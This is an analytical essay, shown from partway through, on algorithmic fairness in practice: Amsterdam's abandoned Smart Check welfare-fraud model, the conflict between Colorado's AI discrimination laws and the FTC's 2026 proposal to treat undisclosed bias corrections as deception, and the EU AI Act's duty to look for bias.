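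A 2024 account of the project on Openresearch.amsterdam differs from that of Lighthouse Reports. According to the 2024 account, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports gives more detail, and its figures come from tests that the city ran on the pilot data. But it also reports that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications. Any claim that Smart Check did better or worse than caseworkers therefore relies on comparing applications from different periods.

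The bias results were also inconclusive. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged one man in ten. A rate 22% higher for women would mean about 98 women wrongly flagged, compared with 80 men. If the model treated both sexes alike, chance would still produce a gap that large about 15% of the time.

The model flagged too many people because its threshold of 0.56 suited the training data, where half the cases were suspicious, but was too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised the threshold. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain.

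Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in late November 2023. Groot Wassink later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The council backed his decision the following April.

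### Who wanted what

The people who built Smart Check thought it would help both applicants and the city. The department had visited every applicant at home for years, and Bodaar wanted to check only those who needed checking. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the team, liked the chance to try something new. De Koning wanted to use evidence to decide whether the model worked.

Most of the official advisers approved, including the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs a University of Amsterdam AI laboratory that the city consulted, warned that a model trained on old investigations would learn their biases.

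Hans de Zwart, a former head of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, had been advising the city informally for nearly two years. When he saw the plan in February 2023, shortly before the pilot, he wanted the city to stop. He warned that balancing the results for migrants as a whole could leave migrant women, or those in certain postcodes, worse off, and that nobody would notice. The pilot's size supports his warning. Dividing 1,600 applicants by sex, parenthood, three age bands and three kinds of nationality gives 36 groups with an average of 44 people each. If the model wrongly flagged a tenth of them, a group of that size would contain four or five wrong flags, too few to compare between groups.

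Members of the elected city council heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to decide.

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, saw a presentation on the model in the autumn of 2021, after the city had been designing it for two years. The presentation covered the bias analysis done so far, but the test that revealed the bias against migrants and men did not take place until May 2022. Two more meetings failed to persuade the council's members, and in March 2022 they advised the city to drop the project because it affected citizens' fundamental rights.

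### An objection that no adjustment could meet

The city acted on part of the council's advice. Members had objected to using age as a sign of risk, and the developers removed it along with other variables. But members also argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, which made it disproportionate to process everyone's personal data in this way, and they complained that the city was using algorithms on its residents without democratic control.

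Better engineering could not address these points. Even a model that made no mistakes would have to score 1,000 people to find 30. Removing a feature or adjusting a weight would change who got flagged, but the city would still treat every applicant as a possible suspect. An applicant could see from the curves which data had raised her score, but that gave her no say in whether the city should score her.

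Dutch law makes a similar distinction. A rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage can be lawful if it has a legitimate aim and is suitable and necessary. Weerts (2026) explains in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands' human rights institute, that "necessary" means the benefit is in proportion to the harm and no milder method would work. Equal false positive shares don't show that a rule meets either condition. Weerts concludes that measurements and technical fixes are never enough to detect and prevent discrimination.

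The city reasonably replied that caseworkers already read every application and that the model was meant to reduce the number of investigations. It said the model looked for honest mistakes that could lead to debt, as well as for fraud. But this would persuade only people who trusted the city to use the model that way, and Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, said they had "distrusted it from the start". Such distrust is hard to remove with safeguards. In a study of benefit recipients described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, offering a right of appeal raised trust in AI decisions only slightly and did not change the recipients' basic rejection of them.

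De Koning doubted that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check, and he blamed emotion and fear of another scandal. That explanation understates the council members' argument about what the city should be doing. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to deal with endless paperwork and benefits that lagged behind the cost of living. De Zwart suggested an algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. It would use much of the same data, and people flagged by mistake would get an unnecessary letter instead of being investigated.

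The council could only advise, so the project continued for another 20 months. Openresearch.amsterdam says citizen participation played a crucial role, and the final decision echoed the members' concerns about bias. But Groot Wassink based it on the pilot's results, not on the members' argument that the city shouldn't run a pilot.

### Whether the measures stood for the values

Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, argues that a trade-off between two measures of a model does not necessarily imply a trade-off between values. A developer who requires fairness or readability has fewer models to choose from, and the best of them may predict less accurately than the best model overall. Fazelpour argues that this does not show, as many people think, that society must give up some accuracy for fairness, because the measures may not capture what people care about, and giving up some of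 one measure can even serve both values in practice.

Labels are one place where a measure can differ from what people value. Fazelpour's example is American software that used healthcare spending as a proxy for healthcare need, which was especially unreliable for Black patients. Correcting such a model may make it worse at predicting spending but better at predicting need. In Amsterdam, the city cared about who would end up in debt, but the label recorded whose application an investigator had thought worth pursuing. The false positive share also depended on that label, so if investigators had judged one group too harshly, both the accuracy and fairness figures were wrong.

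Fazelpour wants developers to fix the label before they weigh the trade-off. For Smart Check, that could have meant investigating a random sample of applicants under agreed criteria. But a random sample would include many people who had given no cause for suspicion, and the project was meant to spare such people from investigation. That would have been a new conflict, which Fazelpour accepts can happen when developers look beyond the model.

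The people around a model also affect the result. According to the register entry, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and someone in a different department made the decision. Suppose the model wrongly flags 100 men and 80 women, and the first employee dismisses half of the men's flags but only a quarter of the women's. Then 50 men and 60 women face an investigation, even though the model wrongly flagged more men. The caseworkers' record suggests this could happen. Yet the city's fairness measure counted flags, regardless of whether they led to a quick second look or a home visit.

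Conditions can also shift after launch. On the test data, reweighting seemed to improve both accuracy and balance, leaving almost no trade-off between them, but in the pilot it improved neither. This is good evidence for Fazelpour's warning about static tests. Smart Check doesn't support the more hopeful claim that a well-chosen sacrifice can serve both values, though one short pilot can't refute it.

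The Participation Council objected that preventing debts conflicted with leaving people alone. That conflict would have remained even if Smart Check had been perfectly accurate and perfectly balanced. A trade-off between measures therefore does not always reflect a real conflict of values, and some conflicts of values do not appear in any measure.

### Two readings of the end

Critics of Smart Check think it shows that fair AI of this kind doesn't work. The city hired consultants, removed sensitive features, tested for bias, corrected what it found, consulted clients and chose a readable model. It still ended up with a system it couldn't defend. De Zwart thinks no amount of care would have helped, because the city was trying to judge people by data about others' past behaviour.

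The opposite reading is that the safeguards worked. The city tried the model on a limited number of people, saw a problem and stopped within months, after spending roughly €535,000. The childcare benefits scandal, by contrast, went on for six years. This is the better account of the pilot, because a test can protect people only if the model can fail it.

It is less convincing about what happened next. The city went back to caseworkers, who wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often, according to its own analysis. Berkers called going back a decision in itself. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Van der Vliet would not defend the caseworkers either, and said the council had always considered the existing system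 discriminatory.

Bodaar said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again, and the register lists Smart Check as out of use. The wider Dutch debate continued in 2026, with more than thirty organisations drafting a national agreement on how to test profiling algorithms for discrimination, as Weerts reports. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion*, published in June 2026, rejects the idea that profiling is a neutral tool, and its subtitle calls profiling a "smokescreen for structural discrimination and inequality".

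Weerts was less certain when asked in April, in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, whether governments should use algorithms to detect fraud at all. Weerts called it a difficult question and suggested that preventing fraud might be better. One difficulty is that nobody can really establish discrimination until it has happened. Amsterdam's tests before the pilot had pointed to the wrong groups, and the city learned this only by flagging real applicants.

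## Colorado, the Federal Trade Commission and the dispute over truthful outputs

Amsterdam's officials chose to correct their welfare model and could drop it when the correction failed. Colorado planned to give companies less choice. Its 2024 law, SB 24-205, required them to guard against discriminatory results from AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. The federal government objected that the law could force AI to produce false results. In 2026 its consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), proposed treating some undisclosed bias corrections as deception.

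### Colorado's first law

SB 24-205 covered AI systems that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education and a few other matters. Companies that built or used these systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which the law defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of a trait such as race, sex or age.

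The law was far-reaching because it included impact. A hiring model that rewards unbroken employment may reject more women than men, even if nobody intended this and sex is not an input. But the word "unlawful" limited the duty. Under federal employment law, for example, an employer may keep a requirement that excludes more women if the job really demands it. A gap in results was therefore a reason to examine a model, but not by itself a violation.

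The law also required a company that used AI to refuse someone to give the main reasons, let the person correct wrong data and offer an appeal. It exempted AI used solely to widen a company's pool of applicants, to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, from counting as algorithmic discrimination. This exemption later drew federal criticism.

### The executive order, the lawsuit and the second law

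President Donald Trump singled out the Colorado law in Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025. *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, quotes the order's warning that the law could "force AI models to produce false results". The order directed the FTC to explain how federal law would preempt (override) state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models".

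On 9 April 2026 xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued to stop the law. Two weeks later the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The department objected that the law required companies to prevent even unintentional disparate impact by race or sex but excused some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

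The objection to disparate impact has some merit, because a company that must avoid racial gaps may start adjusting scores by race. Amsterdam needed people's nationality to set the weights in its correction. But a company can often shrink a gap without classifying anyone, for instance by dropping a requirement that doesn't predict how well people do the job. The exemption was easier to attack because it openly favoured one purpose, though it covered only widening a pool and not the final choice.

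According to PPC Land (2026), a federal court ordered Colorado's attorney general on 27 April not to enforce the law, or any amended version, until the state had finished writing its rules and the court had ruled on the challenge. Colorado then replaced the law, before it took effect, with SB 26-189. The bill passed the state House by 57 votes to 6, became law on 14 May and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

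Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) describes Colorado's replacement law as a lighter framework focused on disclosure. The law still requires informing people about automated decisions and gives them certain rights. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

The FTC objected to the first Colorado law's broad duty to avoid outputs that could have a disparate impact. Its objection to the second version is that a developer might still be liable if a customer uses its product to discriminate. This change suggests that Colorado dropped the broad duty, but developers still have a reason to reduce unequal results.

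### The FTC's reasoning

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared as a proposal on 1 July. It relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's decisions. The law firm Steptoe sets out how the FTC applies this to AI:

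1. AI companies tell customers, openly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow.
2. Customers rely on this. The FTC cites a developer's finding that they accept outputs without checking them more than 90% of the time.
3. A company that secretly steers its system towards some other goal therefore misleads them. One example is training a model to distort factual answers in order to correct "historical injustices".
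4. The company's motive makes no difference, so obeying a state law is no defence.
5. A state law that requires a company to deceive its customers conflicts with Section 5, and federal law overrides it.

The theory doesn't cover ordinary mistakes, because a company doesn't choose them. The FTC also accepts that people want more than accuracy. A passage quoted by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says users may expect a chatbot to balance accuracy against brevity and clarity, or may ask for something untrue because it is entertaining.

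A company can also avoid deception by telling users that its system puts other goals ahead of the ones they would expect. The notice would have to be prominent and persistent, not a sentence buried in the terms of service. Arnold & Porter point out that companies still can't tell whether it would be enough to say that a system's outputs comply with anti-discrimination law.

The FTC's two members approved the proposal unanimously. Public comments closed on 31 July, and a month later the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the statement as a proposal with no effective date. Even a final version would only describe how the FTC intends to use an existing law. It would not be a binding rule, and the agency would have to prove deception in each case.

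### The case for the proposal

The FTC's principle is most persuasive for factual questions. Someone who asks what happened in 1943 can fairly complain if a company has secretly trained its chatbot to give a more agreeable answer. Gemini's users had a similar complaint about its historical pictures. The complaint would be just as fair if the chatbot had been trained to praise the company's products or play down the risks of an advertiser's industry.

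Some commenters supported parts of the proposal, including Sayyed (2026) in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*. Sayyed agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if its designers had a materially different aim from the one users reasonably expect. He also agrees that good motives don't excuse deception and fine print doesn't cure it. He would keep and expand the distinction between deliberate steering and technical error.

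Other arguments for the FTC's policy statement concern state regulation. R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) counts more than 1,800 pending AI-related laws in the United States, most of them in the states. Developers generally can't build a separate version of a model for each state, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rule for everyone. The Cato Institute also credits the FTC with drawing attention to the free speech problems in state laws. These are reasons for a single national policy, but they don't show that correcting bias makes an output false, since fifty different laws would be just as hard to follow if they all improved accuracy.

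Both institutes also want the FTC to limit its own role, and Sayyed questions its evidence. He thinks slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" are too vague to count as promises about how a company trains its model. He says the 90% figure may show that people rely on AI, but it doesn't show what they think its designers are aiming for. He also objects that the FTC's main evidence that companies secretly distort facts is one news report about an employee's remarks.

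Sayyed also objects that the FTC's examples all point in one political direction. The agency warns about "equity" and left-wing ideology but exempts some safety refusals, such as cybersecurity limits. When a system refuses a request for an undisclosed reason, it also steers the user away from what she wanted. He would apply one test to all hidden goals, whatever their politics, and require evidence that customers expected something else.

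### Whether a company can obey both governments

Sayyed's most damaging argument relies on disclosure, the FTC's own remedy for deception. A vendor could adjust its hiring software to comply with Colorado's law and say so clearly wherever an employer sees a score. The employer would then know what it is buying. If disclosure prevents deception, the state and federal laws don't conflict, so federal law doesn't override Colorado's.

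The FTC could reply, as Arnold & Porter explain, that courts sometimes override a state law that obstructs a federal one even when a company could obey both. State laws might push developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. Sayyed doesn't think a burdensome disclosure is enough to make a state law an obstacle. No court has yet tested the FTC's theory.

Federal law also complicates the theory. According to American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, employers can still be liable for disparate impact under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job discrimination. They therefore have a reason to want fairer results from hiring software even in states with no AI law. If a vendor's correction for that purpose counts as steering away from accuracy, the same problem arises without Colorado's law.

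In August 2026 the FTC adopted a separate policy on disparate impact. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* reports that the agency will no longer bring disparate impact cases, though it will still pursue intentional discrimination in credit. The FTC argued that the concept has no clear limit because "almost any conceivable policy or practice affects different groups differently". Unlike the July proposal, the August policy expressly states that it does not affect state law.

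### Whether correcting bias reduces accuracy

The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and about twenty other attorneys general asked the FTC not to adopt the July proposal. They argue that no AI output is neutral, because developers choose the training data, adjust the model and write its instructions. Any of these steps can introduce bias, they say, so removing it is part of making a product work.

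They cite genetic tests that predict disease less well for patients who aren't white, because the training data came mostly from white people. Better data would make such a test both fairer and more accurate. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* also argues that the FTC is wrong to assume any attempt to address bias makes a system less accurate.

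The attorneys general go too far when they say that none of these changes reduces accuracy. If the hypothetical lender's records are correct, for example, approving equal shares of men and women would make its decisions fit those records less well.

Their other argument, which doesn't depend on accuracy, is that customers normally expect a product to obey the law. An employer that buys screening software doesn't want to be sued for using it, so a correction that removes unlawful discrimination may be what the employer expected. This argument covers only legal duties. It doesn't justify changing the answer to a factual question because the developer dislikes the facts.

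### Decisions are not just statements

Civil rights groups reject the idea that a law against discriminatory decisions suppresses the truth. The Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal. The American Civil Liberties Union, or ACLU (2026), makes the legal argument that refusing someone a job or a loan is conduct, and that governments have long regulated discriminatory conduct. On this view, requiring an employer to stop discriminating does not force the employer to say something false, any more than a ban on outdoor fires would.

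The ACLU adds that unregulated systems are often inaccurate. One of LinkedIn's recommendation algorithms favoured men over women because men pursued jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. Correcting for this would have given employers looking for qualified people a better list.

The FTC's main example of deception, a chatbot that gives a distorted answer to a factual question, does not match Colorado's first law, which concerned decisions about people. A chatbot could report every group's real crime rate, and the state could still forbid a landlord's software from using those rates to reject a tenant.

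But software often produces a statement before anyone makes a decision. "This applicant has a 72% chance of a good rating" can be true or false, even if rejecting her is conduct. If a law led the vendor to change that number, the ACLU's comparison with fires would not fully resolve the FTC's concern. A state could instead leave the prediction unchanged and regulate what the employer does with it, though many employers would probably follow the prediction anyway.

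### Who should judge accuracy

Free-speech groups object to the FTC judging accuracy at all. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) explain that a chatbot has no unaltered version to restore. Its first stage of training teaches it to predict text, which doesn't make it truthful or even very useful. Developers then teach it to answer questions, partly by rewarding responses that people prefer, so someone has to choose those people and decide what counts as a good answer.

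The three groups accept that accuracy has a clear meaning in some uses, since a diagnosis or a single fact in a chatbot's answer can be right or wrong. They think its meaning is less clear when software judges job applicants, and that the idea makes no sense for a chatbot's behaviour as a whole.

They compare the proposal to a federal agency telling newspapers that readers expect the truth, and that any newspaper with an undisclosed ideology must change its editing or print a prominent warning. They argue that the First Amendment would forbid this and that AI companies deserve similar protection. A later FTC with different politics could use the same power against a chatbot's answers about climate or vaccines.

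Groups across the political spectrum raised similar objections. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which promotes free enterprise and limited government, also thinks the policy would violate the First Amendment. TechFreedom notes that the FTC has policed claims about public health but not opinions on disputed science or history.

The newspaper comparison is a strong argument against imposing a general duty to be accurate, but a weaker one against enforcing specific promises. A publisher that secretly changed the share prices in a feed it sold as "unedited" would commit fraud, and the three groups accept that the FTC can pursue specific false claims that cause commercial harm. Sayyed suggests limiting the policy to facts that someone can check, such as whether a system used the sources it named or avoided data it promised not to use. This would cover many hidden manipulations without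 asking officials to choose the best answer to a political question.

### What a hiring model's output is true of

The FTC's argument depends on an output being accurate before a company alters it, but accuracy can only be judged by comparing the output with something. At a hypothetical company with 500 men and 500 women, managers have rated 200 men and 150 women as strong performers. A vendor trains a model that predicts every rating correctly, which no real model would do.

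The vendor suspects that managers underrated women, so it changes the model to mark 50 more women as strong, all with records that resemble those of highly rated men. Whether this makes the model more accurate depends on what the vendor measures it against.

| Accuracy measured against | Original model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| The managers' ratings | 100% | 95% |
| The quality of the work, if managers underrated those 50 women | 95% | 100% |
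| The quality of the work, if the managers were right | 100% | 95% |

The ratings are the same in every row, so the vendor can't tell from them whether its correction removed an error or added one. It would need other evidence, such as having people judge samples of work without knowing who did them.

Alternatively, the managers may have judged the work correctly but given men the better clients. The original model would then accurately estimate how well people worked, and the corrected one might accurately estimate how well they would have worked with equally good clients. An employer that plans to share clients fairly needs the second estimate. Similarly, the pneumonia model's low risk estimate for patients with asthma held only when they received intensive care.

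Deception also depends on what the vendor promised. If it sold a tool that "predicts your managers' ratings", an undisclosed bias correction would break that promise. If it sold a tool that "finds the best people" and knew the ratings were prejudiced, leaving the model uncorrected could be deceptive. The IAPP notes the same ambiguity in the FTC's phrase "truth and accuracy", which could mean faithfulness to the training data or to reality.

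### Whether the existing pattern is a neutral baseline

Some people would still say that the vendor should leave the ratings alone, because only changing them takes sides. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised this kind of reasoning in "Lochner's Legacy" (1987). In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. Sunstein argued that the Court treated the existing distribution of wealth and bargaining power as natural, and so saw inaction as neutral and a law that changed the distribution as partisan.

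Sunstein replies that the existing distribution was partly a product of law. Employers and bakers bargained under rules of property and contract that the state had made and enforced. In 1937 the Court upheld a minimum wage for women, reasoning that without one the public in effect subsidises employers who pay too little to live on. The Court now treated leaving the existing distribution alone as a choice that also needed justification.

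The same reasoning applies to the invented company, where managers decided who got the good clients and what counted as strong work. A model that copies their ratings carries those decisions into future hiring. Beaudet, writing for the Digital Chamber, a trade association, likewise told the FTC that no universal neutral baseline exists, because every output reflects data and choices.

However, if no baseline is neutral, any deliberate change to a model's outputs could pass as a correction. A developer who thought the press was unfair to one party could tilt every political answer in that party's favour and claim to be removing bias. There would then be no way to address the FTC's worry about hidden agendas, because nobody could tell a distortion from a correction.

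Sunstein's argument is only that the existing distribution isn't automatically a fair starting point for deciding who gets what. Facts about that distribution are still true, and they remain the baseline for factual questions. A chatbot that said half of American chief executives were women would be wrong, however unjust the reasons for the real gap.

A decision about whom to interview also needs a baseline, but the developer has to choose and defend one, such as the quality of work judged without names or the standard set by discrimination law. If the developer states that choice, others can test whether the correction works as the developer says. The developer who tilted political answers could also state a baseline, but users could then see it and object. Disclosure is therefore useful whether or not the original output was neutral, though it doesn't settle which baseline is fair.

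### Europe's duty to look for bias

The European Union's AI Act requires some of the corrections that the FTC's proposal might discourage. Under Article 10, companies that build high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit scoring, must examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must also take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce such biases. If they have no other effective way to do this, they may use sensitive data such as people's ethnicity, under strict safeguards.

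The Act was originally due to apply these duties to hiring and credit systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the proposed latest date was 2 August 2028.

The Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and companies must state their accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The invented vendor would therefore have to check its managers' ratings for bias and report its model's accuracy. But the Act doesn't specify whether to measure accuracy against the ratings or the work itself, so the vendor would have to choose a measure and explain it.
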